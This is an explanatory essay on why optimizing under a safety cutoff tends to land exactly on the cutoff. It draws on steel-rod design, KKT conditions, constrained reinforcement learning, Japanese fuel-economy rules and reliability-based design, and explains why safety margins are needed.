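# Why optimization ends at the safety cutoff, and how safety margins keep a gap

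## Safety cutoffs and the gap above them

A safety cutoff is the lowest level of safety that a person or organisation will accept. Building codes have cutoffs for the strength of structures, toxicologists use them for doses of chemicals, and nuclear regulators set them for the temperature of reactor fuel. Many options usually meet the cutoff, and people choose among them by some other measure, such as cost or speed. The safety of the final choice depends on where the cutoff is and how far above it the choice falls.

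The "three-second rule" is a simple cutoff that requires highway drivers to stay at least three seconds behind the car in front. At 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, that is a distance of 90 metres. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) begins with a driver who is closing fast on another car, remembers the rule, slows down and starts counting. Once just over three seconds behind, the driver relaxes. The rule gives the driver no reason to drop back to five seconds, and the wish to arrive is a reason not to.

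Three seconds is itself a compromise. Clausen and Cantwell suggest that two seconds would leave too little room for differences in people's reaction times, which vary widely, while four would be more than anyone needs because three is already safe enough. This is a form of "satisficing", or settling for good enough.

### Choosing in two steps

The driver first rules out every following distance shorter than three seconds, and then takes the shortest of those that remain, because it puts the car furthest along the road. The same two steps apply to any choice with a safety cutoff. Write s(x) for the safety score of option x, a number that rises as the option gets safer, and c for the cutoff. A permitted option is one with s(x) ≥ c. The objective, f(x), is the performance that the chooser wants as much of as possible. The choice is then:

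maximize f(x) among all options x with s(x) ≥ c.

Where the chooser wants little of something, such as weight or cost, f(x) is that quantity with its sign reversed.

Researchers who study decisions call the first step a conjunctive rule. *Testing Decision Rules for Multiattribute Decision Making* (Seidl and Traub, 1996) represents each option as a list of attribute levels, a = (a₁, a₂, …, a_K), and the chooser's minimum levels as c = (c₁, c₂, …, c_K). An option survives only if it reaches the minimum on every attribute. The rule is "noncompensatory" because a high level of one attribute cannot make up for a low level of another. A compensatory rule must specify exactly how much improvement in one attribute offsets a given loss in another. A weak but very cheap bridge might win under a compensatory rule, but a conjunctive rule would reject it at any price if its strength fell below the minimum.

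Seidl and Traub borrow an illustration from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. To stay alive, a person needs every vital organ to work above a certain level. An excellent heart and liver don't help a patient who has lost their only kidney. Many safety requirements work the same way. A light rod still drops its load if it snaps, so it makes sense to check the rod's strength separately from its weight.

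A conjunctive rule can narrow the field, but it seldom leaves a single option. Raising the minimum levels until only one option remained would settle the choice, and if safety were the only attribute, this would pick the safest option. The two-step choice instead keeps the cutoff fixed and uses f(x) to choose among the options that meet it. There is evidence that people choose in similar stages. Seidl and Traub cite earlier research in which subjects facing many alternatives began with simple noncompensatory rules and weighed attributes against each other only when few alternatives remained. In their own experiment, the conjunctive rule satisfactorily fitted the choices of certain groups of subjects.

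Once an option is permitted, any further safety has no effect on the choice. An option that clears the cutoff by 1 and another that clears it by 100 are compared in the second step only on f(x). Clausen and Cantwell give the example of a drug maker who finds that a drug is "safe enough", stops looking for safer alternatives and turns to making production cheaper. In structural engineering, Ditlevsen and Madsen's *Structural Reliability Methods* (2005) uses "just sufficiently safe" for a structure that meets the code's requirement with nothing to spare. Clausen and Cantwell read this to mean that any further strength is supererogatory, more than anyone can reasonably demand. The same applies in nuclear safety analysis. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007), the result of an accident calculation may be arbitrarily close to the limit, provided that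 it does not exceed it.

Using a cutoff means treating safety as all-or-nothing instead of balancing it against everything else. Clausen and Cantwell argue that finding the best balance requires knowing the probabilities of the bad outcomes, putting all the values at stake on one scale, and having time to do the calculation. A driver at 108 km/h cannot do any of this, and toxicologists cannot ethically test a chemical on people to find out how dangerous it is. A cutoff is easy to apply, and whoever set it has already done some of the weighing. This is a fair defence of cutoffs as a practical method, though Clausen and Cantwell add that any verdict of "sufficiently safe" reached this way is provisional.

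### Where harm begins, where the rule accepts, where the designer aims

The failure limit is the level of safety at which harm occurs, and it can differ from the cutoff. For the driver, it is the following time at which a sudden stop by the car ahead would cause a crash. That time depends on the brakes, the road and the driver's reactions, and may be well under three seconds. A driver who follows at 2.8 seconds has broken the three-second rule but may still be able to stop in time.

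Engineers have worked out these distinctions at length for reactor fuel. The fuel sits in thin metal tubes, called cladding, which hold in the radioactive material. Cladding becomes brittle if it gets too hot in an accident, so a widely used rule caps its temperature at 1,204 °C for the most severe losses of cooling water. (Lower temperatures are safer, so the safety score is the temperature with its sign reversed.) The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency traces such limits to the 1970s, when regulators knew too little about how fuel behaves in accidents and built in caution at almost every stage. It also notes that exceeding a limit does not necessarily mean the cladding fails.

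*Safety margins in deterministic safety analysis* (Viktorov, 2011), a paper from the Canadian nuclear regulator, describes how far the safety cutoff should be from the point of failure. Experimenters first test components until some of them fail. The failure limit separates the conditions with essentially no failures from those where failures have a real likelihood. If tests are few, the true boundary could lie anywhere between the conditions that components survived and those that broke them, and Viktorov would then set the limit close to the conditions they survived. The cutoff, which Viktorov calls the analysis limit or acceptance criterion, belongs further to the safe side, because a test rig differs from a reactor in scale and conditions, reactor parts age, and there may be effects nobody has thought of. Nobody can quantify these things, so engineers have to judge how large the gap should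 be. It can be an added amount, like the minimum distance between aircraft that *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) mentions, or a factor of safety, a number by which engineers multiply the expected load.

Viktorov argues that a result right at the cutoff can be safe only if the cutoff is far enough from the failure limit. Some of the limits in use did not meet this condition because regulators or designers had set them at or very near the failure limit. A plant whose predicted temperature just met such a limit complied with the rule, even though the prediction put it on the verge of damage.

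The designer's target is a third level, which may or may not be the same as the cutoff. A driver could aim for three and a half seconds so that small changes of speed do not bring the car under three. Reactor operators similarly use what Viktorov calls an action limit, a reading at which they step in before the plant reaches the limit it must not cross. The designer has to decide separately to aim above the cutoff, because the second step of the choice does not count the extra margin in an option's favor.

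The gap is the distance between the true safety score of the chosen option and the failure limit. The more common word, "margin", has caused confusion. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found that some experts measured the safety margin to the regulatory criterion and others to a point beyond it, so people in the same discussion could mean different things without noticing. It also reports a third definition, commonly accepted in the industry, which is the distance from the safety limit to the point of failure. Suppose that cladding would reach 1,150 °C in an accident, that the limit is 1,204 °C, and that damage would begin at 1,300 °C. The margin is then 54, 150 or 96 degrees under these three definitions, and the gap is 150 degrees. If a change to the plant raised the temperature to the limit, the gap would shrink to 96 degrees, all of which would exist because the limit was set below the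 point of damage.

### True scores and measured ones

A chooser can apply a cutoff only to a measured or predicted score, which may differ from the true score. Suppose a driver tries to stay at least three seconds behind the next car by counting without a stopwatch. If the driver counts too fast and reaches "three" after 2.7 seconds, the gap at 108 km/h is 81 metres instead of 90, which is below the cutoff even though the driver's count meets it.

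Better instruments reduce this problem but don't remove it. NIST's *Measurement Uncertainty*, a guide from the US national measurement institute, defines measurement uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after a measurement. In one example, a reference solution has a certified tin content of 10.011 milligrams per gram, plus or minus 0.025. This expresses a belief, held with 95% probability, that the true value lies between 9.986 and 10.036. If a rule required at least 10.000, the solution would pass on its certified value even though its true content could be 9.990.

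In design there is often nothing to measure yet, so the score is calculated. Viktorov therefore distinguishes a plant's actual safety from the safety "demonstrated by analysis". If analysts discover that their older computer codes underestimated a dangerous effect, the calculated distance to the limit shrinks even though the plant has not changed. Analysts can also increase the calculated distance without changing the plant, by replacing cautious assumptions with more refined models. Ditlevsen and Madsen similarly argue that the calculated reliability of a structure reflects the engineer's knowledge as well as the structure itself, and that new information will generally change it.

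Ditlevsen and Madsen also imagine an engineer who can predict a structure's strength exactly and knows for certain the greatest load it will ever bear. This engineer could safely make the structure just strong enough to carry that load. If there is any doubt about either figure, the engineer must decide how much stronger than the greatest expected load the structure should be. They think that theory alone cannot settle this, and that engineers must also draw on the accumulated experience of their profession.

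### A steel rod at the least weight

A designer wants the lightest steel rod that can carry a load of 100 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of ten tonnes. The only thing left to choose is the rod's cross-section, A, in square centimetres. Each square centimetre of this steel can bear 25 kN before it yields (begins to stretch permanently), so the rod's strength is 25A kN. Each square centimetre also adds about 0.785 kg per metre of length, so the rod's weight is proportional to A.

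In the notation above, the safety score is the strength, s(A) = 25A, the cutoff is c = 100, and the objective f(A) is the weight with its sign reversed.

| Cross-section A (cm²) | Strength (kN) | Weight per metre (kg) | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 90 | 2.83 | no |
| 4.0 | 100 | 3.14 | yes |
| 4.4 | 110 | 3.45 | yes |
| 5.0 | 125 | 3.93 | yes |

The rod of 3.6 cm² is the lightest in the table, but it is ruled out at the first step. The lightest permitted rod, including sizes between those listed, has A = 4, because 25A ≥ 100 requires A ≥ 4. This rod would be sufficient for the engineer with perfect knowledge. The failure limit is the actual load, since a rod fails when its true strength is less than that. If the load is exactly 100 kN and the steel is exactly as strong as expected, the failure limit equals the cutoff and the gap is zero.

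Real loads and steel strengths vary, so 100 kN and 25A kN are best treated as averages. The standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their average, is 10 kN for the load and 8% of the average for the strength. The normal curve, a symmetrical bell shape, describes many quantities well. About 68% of its values lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two.

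This is a standard way to model such a problem. TU Delft's *Limit State Function*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, also uses independent normal curves for the strength and load of a steel rod, though its rod is much thinner, at 10 square millimetres. The figure of 8% is realistic too. For ordinary structural steel, the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS)'s *Probabilistic Model Code, Part 3, Resistance Models* puts the standard deviation of the yield strength at 7% of its average, based mainly on European evidence, and notes that engineers in the United States and Canada have used values about 50% higher. The normal curve is a simplification. JCSS recommends a log-normal curve, which is lopsided and never goes below zero. Hansson warns that test data often cannot show which of several curves is right, and that the choice matters little near the average but can matter a great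 deal for rare, extreme values.

For the rod with A = 4, a standard deviation of 8% is 8 kN of strength. It is larger for a thicker rod, 10 kN at A = 5, because the percentage applies to a greater strength. The load varies by 10 kN whichever rod the designer picks, and it varies independently of the strength of the steel.

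## Why the best permitted option tends to sit on the cutoff

The lightest permitted rod has exactly the strength that the cutoff requires. The same thing happens in many other problems where a chooser maximizes performance subject to a cutoff. The argument for expecting it has four premises:

1. The best option overall falls below the cutoff.
2. From any permitted option with safety to spare, a small step leads to an option that performs better.
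3. The objective gives no credit for surplus safety.
4. The search is good enough to find the step.

When an option has safety to spare, the better-performing option next to it also passes, because a small step changes the safety score only slightly. Surplus safety doesn't count toward the objective, so a good search takes the step. It can settle only on the cutoff, where the steps that improve performance lead to options that fail.

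### Testing the premises

People usually set a safety cutoff because choosers would otherwise go below it, so the option that would be best without the cutoff normally fails it. The lightest rod, for example, has A = 0 and no strength. A driver who cared only about arriving early would leave no space behind the car in front. A drug that works best at a dose far below the toxic one is an exception, because a safety limit on the dose makes no difference to a doctor who wants the best effect.

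A rod of 4.4 cm² is 10 kN stronger than required. Removing 0.1 cm² makes it about 0.08 kg per metre lighter and 2.5 kN weaker, so the thinner rod is better and still permitted. After four such steps, the rod is down to 4.0 cm² and has no surplus strength. A fifth step would reduce its strength to 97.5 kN, below the required 100 kN.

When several quantities can vary at once, the direction of the step matters too. In their textbook chapter *Theory of Constrained Optimization*, Nocedal and Wright minimize x₁ + x₂ over a disc of radius √2 centred on the origin. From any point strictly inside the disc, a short enough move down and to the left lowers the sum and stays in the disc, so no interior point is the solution. From every point on the rim except (−1, −1), some move also lowers the sum without leaving the disc. At (−1, −1), every move that lowers the sum leaves the disc, so that point is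 the solution.

The designer's objective is weight alone, so a rod gets no credit for having 25 kN to spare. Other objectives unintentionally give some credit for surplus safety. For example, a thicker rod takes longer to rust through, so a buyer who wants a long-lasting rod may pay for some of the extra steel.

A poor search can leave a gap by accident, since a designer who tries three sizes and stops may never get to 4.0 cm². But a search can also miss the best option and still use up all the surplus. Nocedal and Wright give a problem that has a single solution without its constraint and many local solutions with it. A local solution is better than its permitted neighbours but perhaps not better than options further away. A search that moves in small steps could stop at any of these local solutions, and they all lie on the boundary of the permitted region.

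The premises overlap, because if a small step can always improve on an option with safety to spare, no such option can be the best overall. It is still useful to check separately whether the best option overall has safety to spare, since that is often easier. In some problems, including the one with robots below, showing that it does not is also enough to guarantee that the small step exists.

### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

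The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions put the small-step argument into equations. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published them in 1951. According to Farina's MIT lecture notes, *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions* (2025), people later discovered that William Karush had derived them in an unpublished master's thesis more than ten years earlier.

The conditions use the gradient of a function, written ∇f, which points in the direction in which f rises fastest and is longer where the rise is steeper. When a chooser maximizes f(x) subject to s(x) ≥ c, the best option x normally comes with a number λ, the multiplier, that satisfies four conditions:

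- **s(x) ≥ c.** The option passes the cutoff.
- **∇f(x) + λ∇s(x) = 0.** The direction that improves performance fastest is exactly opposite to the direction that improves safety fastest. If λ is zero, performance is level at x, and a small step in any direction gains nothing to a first approximation.
- **λ ≥ 0.** Relaxing the cutoff never makes the best achievable performance worse.
- **λ(s(x) − c) = 0.** Either the multiplier is zero or the option has no safety to spare.

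The last condition is called complementary slackness. If the best option has safety to spare, s(x) − c is positive, so λ must be zero. The second condition then reduces to ∇f(x) = 0, which means the option is at a level point of the objective, such as the top of a peak. That point would be level even without the cutoff. If the objective has no level point among the options with safety to spare, the best permitted option must be on the cutoff.

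For the rod, weight is proportional to cross-section, so the objective can be f(A) = −A, and the safety score is s(A) = 25A. Because A is the only variable, the gradients are ordinary slopes, −1 and 25. The second condition becomes −1 + 25λ = 0, which gives λ = 0.04. Because λ is not zero, complementary slackness requires 25A = 100, so A = 4.

The multiplier λ, which economists call the shadow price, is the rate at which the best achievable result changes as the cutoff moves. A large multiplier means that the best performance depends heavily on where the cutoff is. Here, each extra kilonewton in the cutoff requires another 0.04 cm² of steel, or about 31 grams per metre of rod. Raising the cutoff from 100 to 125 kN adds 1 cm², and lowering it from 100 to 90 kN saves 0.4 cm². The rate is constant here because strength and weight both grow in proportion to A. In most problems it changes as the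 cutoff moves, so λ applies only to small changes. Nocedal and Wright derive this interpretation by shifting a constraint slightly and following the solution as it moves.

The designer would choose a rod thicker than the 4 cm² cutoff only if each spare kilonewton of strength were worth more than the 31 grams of steel per metre needed to provide it. If the designer valued each spare kilonewton at 20 grams per metre, for example, 4 cm² would still be the best choice.

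Both factors in the complementary slackness condition can be zero at once if the best option overall lies exactly on the cutoff. Nocedal and Wright call such a constraint weakly active. The chosen option meets the cutoff with no margin, but the chooser would gain nothing from a slightly lower cutoff.

In some problems the best option does not satisfy the KKT conditions. Farina gives the example of maximizing x when y must be at least 0 and at most (1 − x)³. The permitted region narrows to a sharp point at x = 1, y = 0, which is the best option, yet no multipliers satisfy the conditions there. The conditions treat curved limits as straight near the chosen point. Here the straight limits allow the whole line y = 0, including points where x is greater than 1, which the original limits forbid. Mathematicians rule out such cases with assumptions called constraint qualifications. The small-step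 argument still holds, since the best option in Farina's example lies on its limits.

An option that meets the conditions is certain to be the best one if f and s are both concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on either graph never passes above that graph, and if at least one option passes with safety to spare. Otherwise, it may not be the best. The rod satisfies these requirements, because straight-line functions count as concave, so no permitted rod is lighter than the one with A = 4.

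### Policies with a cost limit

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem in which the small step follows from the assumption that the best option overall is over the limit. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act. The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each moment a robot, for example, is in some state, such as a position in a room. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

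In a constrained Markov decision process, each action has a cost as well as a reward, such as one point for every moment spent in a hazardous area. The programmer looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit, d. Rewards and costs count for less the later they come. The safety score is the negative of the expected total cost, so the cutoff is −d.

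The theorem covers processes with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that at least one policy has an expected cost within the limit d, and that every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds that limit. Every optimal permitted policy then has an expected cost of exactly d.

The proof works by mixing two policies. Suppose the limit is 25 and someone proposes a cautious policy, with a cost of 20 and a reward of 10, as the best permitted one. Compare it with a bold policy that has the highest reward of all, 18, at a cost of 60. The bold policy must have a higher reward than the cautious one because the theorem assumes that no reward-maximizing policy is within the limit.

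We can also choose between the two policies by tossing a weighted coin before each run, following the bold one with probability t and the cautious one otherwise. The expected reward is then 10 + 8t and the expected cost is 20 + 40t. Any t above zero raises the reward, and the cost stays within the limit of 25 as long as t is no more than 1/8. At t = 1/8 the reward is 11, so the cautious policy was not the best. In general, if the cautious policy costs C₁ and the bold one C₂, the mixture is permitted up to t = (d − C₁)/(C₂ − C₁). This is positive whenever the cautious policy costs less than the limit d, so any policy that leaves some of the limit unused can be improved in the same way.

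The coin toss is not quite a policy in the required sense, because the robot has to remember how the coin fell. Fan and colleagues solve this by representing each policy with its occupancy measure, the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action, with later moments counting for less. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a single policy whose shares are the average of theirs, and it has the same expected reward and cost as the coin toss.

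The theorem requires the limit to apply to average cost. With the coin toss, one run in eight follows a policy whose expected cost is 60, more than twice the limit. A designer who needs one rod cannot get an intermediate size by averaging a 2 cm² rod with a 6 cm² rod. If every item has to pass, the small step must come from something other than mixing.

The theorem also covers all possible policies, but programmers usually train a neural network, which can represent only some of them. Fan and colleagues extend the result only to networks that can achieve the highest reward available to any permitted policy. If a network can't, its best permitted policy may lie inside the limit.

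They also calculate what unused budget is worth. Let gᵣ and g꜀ be the gradients of reward and cost with respect to the parameters, and let u be the unused budget. If the programmer shifts the parameters in the direction that raises cost fastest, far enough to spend a fraction β of the budget, the reward changes by approximately

βu × (gᵣ · g꜀)/|g꜀|².

The last factor is the rate of reward gained per unit of cost. It is positive when the changes that raise cost also tend to raise reward. If it is negative, spending budget lowers the reward. With u = 5, β = 0.5 and a rate of 0.2, the reward rises by about 0.5 and half the budget is left. This approximation holds only when u is small enough. When an optimal policy is on the limit, the rate equals the multiplier.

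Fan and colleagues built a training method, BSPG, on these results. One part of each update raises reward while holding cost roughly steady. Another part moves cost towards the limit, lowering it if the policy is over the limit and raising it if the policy is under. The proof that cost converges to the limit does not assume that the best policy's cost is at the limit. On a task where the limit makes no difference to the best policy, the method could therefore raise cost to the limit without gaining any reward.

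Fan and colleagues tested BSPG on a navigation task from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with costs. The robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs cost for entering unsafe areas. BSPG earned more reward than two earlier methods, CRPO and ESPO, and kept its cost near the limit, while the other two ended with costs well below it. The earlier methods left this gap because they failed to find permitted policies with higher rewards. This is only one task, and Fan and colleagues do not claim that the methods would rank the same way on others.

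*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared its method with eleven others on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. Four of the tasks involve navigation. The other five reward a simulated body for moving forward and penalize it for going too fast.

| Task | Average cost under CSPO late in training (limit 25) |
|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.7 |
| PointButton | 24.4 |
| CarGoal | 24.0 |
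| CarButton | 23.4 |
| Ant | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 18.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 15.5 |
| Hopper | 7.1 |
| Swimmer | 4.8 |

On five of the nine tasks, CSPO ended within two points of the cost limit. On HalfCheetah it ended far below the limit, apparently because it failed to find better permitted policies. Such policies existed, since a rival method, FOCOPS, earned a reward of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, against 2,008 for CSPO. On Hopper, CSPO earned 1,692 at a cost of 7.1, while another rival, C-TRPO, earned no more (1,597) at three times the cost (23.2). Either the limit hardly matters on Hopper or all the methods failed to find a better policy, and these results cannot show which.

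### When the choice stays above the cutoff

A cutoff does not bind if something else already keeps the choice above it. Suppose the rod must also stretch by no more than 1 millimetre per metre under the load of 100 kN. A steel rod stretches by about 5/A millimetres per metre under that load, so A must be at least 5. The lightest permitted rod now has a strength of 125 kN, 25 kN above the cutoff. The multiplier on strength is zero, and the designer would pick the same rod if the strength cutoff were 90 or 120 kN.

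Minimizing weight has left this rod with no margin on stretch, however. Its spare strength is a by-product of the stretch rule. If the client drops that rule, the lightest permitted rod goes back to 4 cm², with no spare strength.

The argument can also fail when the objective has two peaks. Suppose a buyer wants the cheapest rod instead of the lightest. Rods made to order cost €10 per square centimetre for each metre of length, but a factory mass-produces the 5 cm² size and sells it for €36 a metre. The cheapest option overall is still to use no rod, but that isn't permitted. A rod of exactly 4 cm², the smallest permitted size, costs €40 a metre, so the buyer chooses the mass-produced rod and gets 25 kN of spare strength.

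The small-step premise fails at 5 cm² because a slightly thinner rod would have to be made to order and would cost nearly €50. Rods below 3.6 cm² would cost less than the €36 mass-produced rod, but they are all too weak. The objective has one peak at zero and another at 5 cm², and the second is the best permitted option even though it lies well above the cutoff. A buyer who started with a made-to-order rod of 4.4 cm² and kept making it thinner would stop at 4.0 cm² and miss the cheaper 5 cm² rod. If the mass-produced rod cost more than €40, the cheapest permitted rod would be on the cutoff again.

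Gaps also appear when there are few options. If a supplier stocks rods of 3.6, 4.4 and 5.0 cm², the lightest permitted one is 4.4 cm² and has 10 kN to spare. If the supplier then adds a 4.1 cm² rod, the designer switches to it and the surplus falls to 2.5 kN. The rule and the original rods haven't changed, but the designer ends up with a weaker rod because there are more to choose from.

The average size of such an accidental gap depends on the number of permitted rods and the range of their strengths. Suppose N permitted rods have strengths spread evenly at random over a range R above the cutoff, and the designer picks the lightest, which is also the weakest. The N strengths divide the range into N + 1 stretches, which by symmetry have the same average length. Since the stretches add up to R, each is R/(N + 1) long on average, including the gap between the cutoff and the weakest rod.

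If the strengths run from 100 to 150 kN, R is 50. The average surplus is 10 kN with 4 rods, 1 kN with 49 and 0.1 kN with 499. The chance of a large surplus falls even faster. The nearest rod is more than g above the cutoff only if all N rods are, which has probability (1 − g/R)ᴺ. The chance of a surplus of more than 10 kN is 41% with 4 rods and about 1 in 56,000 with 49.

This calculation relies on a trade-off between performance and safety. A wider search removes the gap only because lighter rods are also weaker. If a rod's weight were unrelated to its strength, the lightest of the N rods would be equally likely to have any strength in the range, and its surplus would average R/2 however many rods the designer looked at.

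### Japanese cars at the weight steps

Carmakers can adjust their products finely, so they have many options near any step in a regulation. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) studied how carmakers responded to Japan's fuel-economy rules, which set lower targets for heavier weight classes. Under the older version, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car at or just above that weight. A carmaker could therefore make the rule easier to meet by adding weight, but only if the car crossed a step. Weight beyond that step brought no further benefit until the next one.

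The data cover all new vehicle models sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 configurations a year. Ito and Sallee sorted them into weight bands of 10 kg and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands at the steps, to estimate how many models each band would contain without the steps. At 1,520 kg there were 3.75 times as many models as the curve predicted, an excess of about 285. They estimate that carmakers had made about 10% of all models heavier because of the rule, by 110 kg on average. That average is probably too low, because the method assumes that no car moved up by more than one step.

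When the government introduced a new set of steps in 2009, the clusters of models moved to them. If carmakers had favoured 1,520 kg for engineering or marketing reasons, the clusters would probably not have moved.

In 2009 the government also introduced a subsidy of about $1,000 ($700 for very small "kei" cars) for buyers of any model that met the new fuel-economy target for its weight. Ito and Sallee matched 675 models sold in 2008 with their 2012 versions. The models that gained the subsidy usually ended up just above the cutoff, and models that had started close to the cutoff were more likely to gain the subsidy. Apart from kei cars, most models that gained it became both heavier and more fuel-efficient. The targets for kei cars hardly varied with weight, and most of the kei cars that qualified became more fuel-efficient and slightly lighter.

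The premises fit this case well. Improving a car's fuel economy costs money, and a model that slightly beat its target earned no more than one that just met it, although larger incentives began at 10% and 20% above the target. The sharp clusters show that engineers could control weight to within about 10 kg. The study is less direct evidence about safety, because the cutoffs concerned fuel economy. It also counts models instead of cars sold. But the extra weight did affect safety, because heavier cars are more dangerous to people outside them, and the fuel rules did not measure that danger. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that the added weight causes 103 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's five million new cars.

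## Why an option on the cutoff may not meet it

The lightest permitted rod, at 4 cm², has an average strength of 100 kN and must carry an average load of 100 kN. Both vary, and the rod fails when the load exceeds its strength. The difference between them follows a normal curve centred on zero, so the rod has a 50% chance of failing even though it passed the cutoff.

For other sizes, the difference averages 25A − 100. The strength has a standard deviation of 2A (8% of 25A) and the load one of 10. Independent variations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the chance of failure is

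Φ(−(25A − 100)/√(4A² + 100)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its average.

| Cross-section A (cm²) | Average surplus strength (kN) | Standard deviation of the difference (kN) | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0 | 12.8 | 50% |
| 4.1 | 2.5 | 12.9 | 42% |
| 4.4 | 10 | 13.3 | 23% |
| 5.0 | 25 | 14.1 | 3.9% |
| 6.0 | 50 | 15.6 | 0.07% |

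The 6 cm² rod is deep inside the permitted region and fails only about once in 1,500 times, even though the errors affecting it are slightly larger than those affecting the 4 cm² rod. Its average strength is 1.5 times the average load. Aircraft designers traditionally use the same ratio. Acar, Kale and Haftka estimate in *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety* that this ratio alone corresponds to a failure chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

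Extra steel lowers the chance of failure most near the cutoff. The first 0.1 cm² lowers it by 8 percentage points, while going from 5.0 to 5.1 cm² lowers it by only about one. Researchers at NASA found a similar pattern when they minimized the weight of airframe parts at different levels of reliability. Their graph of weight against reliability was an inverted S centred on a 50% probability of success.

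Reducing the errors does not make a rod exactly on the cutoff less likely to fail. If the designer halved both standard deviations, the 4.4 cm² rod's chance of failure would fall from 23% to 7%, but the 4 cm² rod's would still be 50%. Only its typical shortfall would be smaller. The 50% figure assumes that 25 kN per square centimetre is a true average. A designer who uses a deliberately low figure for the steel has already added a margin.

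Even tiny errors can cause large shortfalls in some problems. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, took 90 problems from the public NETLIB collection and randomly changed the coefficients that looked like measured quantities by 0.01%. In 13 of the problems, the original best solution then broke some constraints by more than half of the required amount. One constraint required a sum to be at least 23.4, and in the worst case the sum fell short by about 105, or 4.5 times the requirement. Changes of 0.01% can do this only if the terms in the sum have a total size of more than a million and almost cancel out. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also found solutions protected against errors ten times as large, and these were at most 1% worse on the objective.

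### Two constraints with nothing to spare

Suppose a designer needs two 4 cm² rods, each with its own load. If their errors are independent, the chance that both hold is only 25% (½ × ½). With ten such rods, the chance that all hold is about 1 in 1,000.

Errors are often related, however. For two normal errors with correlation ρ, the chance that both constraints hold is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π,

with the arcsine in radians. It rises from 25% at ρ = 0 to 50% at ρ = 1, where the constraints always hold or fail together. If the two rods' loads always rise and fall together but their strengths vary independently, the correlation is 100/164, or 0.61, and both rods hold about 35% of the time.

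Computational Design Lab's *Reliability-based Design* works through a textbook example with two variables. The designer minimizes

f = x₁² − x₁/2 − x₂ − 2

subject to

g₁ = x₁² − 4x₁ + x₂ + 1 ≤ 0,

g₂ = x₁²/2 + x₂² − x₁ − 4 ≤ 0,

with x₁ between −3 and 5 and x₂ between −3 and 4. At the best point, g₁ and g₂ are both zero, so both constraints are active. The example then treats x₁ and x₂ as normally distributed around the chosen values, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. A simulation with 500,000 random pairs gives the chance that each constraint holds. In a second search, each constraint must hold with a probability of at least 99%, a method that engineers call reliability-based design optimization.

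| | Ordinary optimum | Reliability-based optimum |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.062 | 1.156 |
| x₂ | 2.121 | 1.651 |
| f (lower is better) | −3.523 | −2.893 |
| g₁ at the chosen point | 0 | −0.64 |
| g₂ at the chosen point | 0 | −1.76 |
| First constraint holds | 49.3% | 98.96% |
| Second constraint holds | 49.8% | 99.01% |
| Both hold | about 38% | about 98% or more |

The extra reliability worsens the objective by 0.63. The ordinary optimum's figures are slightly below 50% because of the squared terms. For example, an upward error in x₂ raises x₂² by more than an equal downward error lowers it.

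The two constraints are correlated because both depend on the same x₁ and x₂, and an unexpectedly large x₂ pushes both towards failure. Near the chosen point the correlation is about 0.72, and the formula above gives the ordinary optimum a total reliability of 38%. An earlier version of the example by Computational Design Lab gives 24.5%, because it multiplies the two separate reliabilities as if the constraints were independent. Assuming independence makes little difference for the reliability-based optimum, where the two chances of failure add up to about 2%, so both constraints must hold about 98% of the time or more.

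The reliability-based optimum also lies on a cutoff, because the search gives up only as much performance as is needed to meet the 99% requirement. When the simulation checks the chosen point with fresh random numbers, the first constraint holds 98.96% of the time, just short of 99%.

Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, report the same pattern for a pair of telecommunication satellites that share a rocket. They maximized how long the first satellite could hold its position in orbit. The best design lasted 20.43 years and exactly met the limits on the time taken to reach the final orbit and the amount of propellant. When they allowed for 18 uncertain quantities, such as thruster efficiency, the design broke these limits in 50.45% and 50.30% of simulations, respectively. It had room to spare on three other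 limits and broke none of them. Another design broke the first two limits in only 0.00% and 0.26% of simulations and lasted 20.09 years, about four months less.

### Where the errors come from

A 50% chance of failure can mean that half of all rods fail, or that there is an even chance that nearly all do. Acar, Haftka and colleagues (2009), in *Including the Effects of Future Tests in Aircraft Structural Design*, separate errors that affect every aircraft of a model from variation between individual aircraft. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 rods, each with a cross-section of 4 cm² and meant to carry exactly 100 kN. If only the strength of individual rods varies, about 500 will be too weak. If the rods are identical but the designer's figure for the steel's strength is wrong, either all 1,000 will be too weak or none will. Testing a few rods would expose the shared error, but if strength varies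 from rod to rod, it would reveal little about which of the others are weak.

**Measurement.** The designer estimates the steel's average strength by testing samples. With 50 samples, a typical number in aircraft work, and a standard deviation of 8%, the estimated average has a standard deviation of 8%/√50, or about 1.1%. Testing four times as many samples would halve this. In the satellite study, error in gauging the propellant left at the end of the satellite's life was involved in 37% of the variance in the propellant figure, more than any other source.

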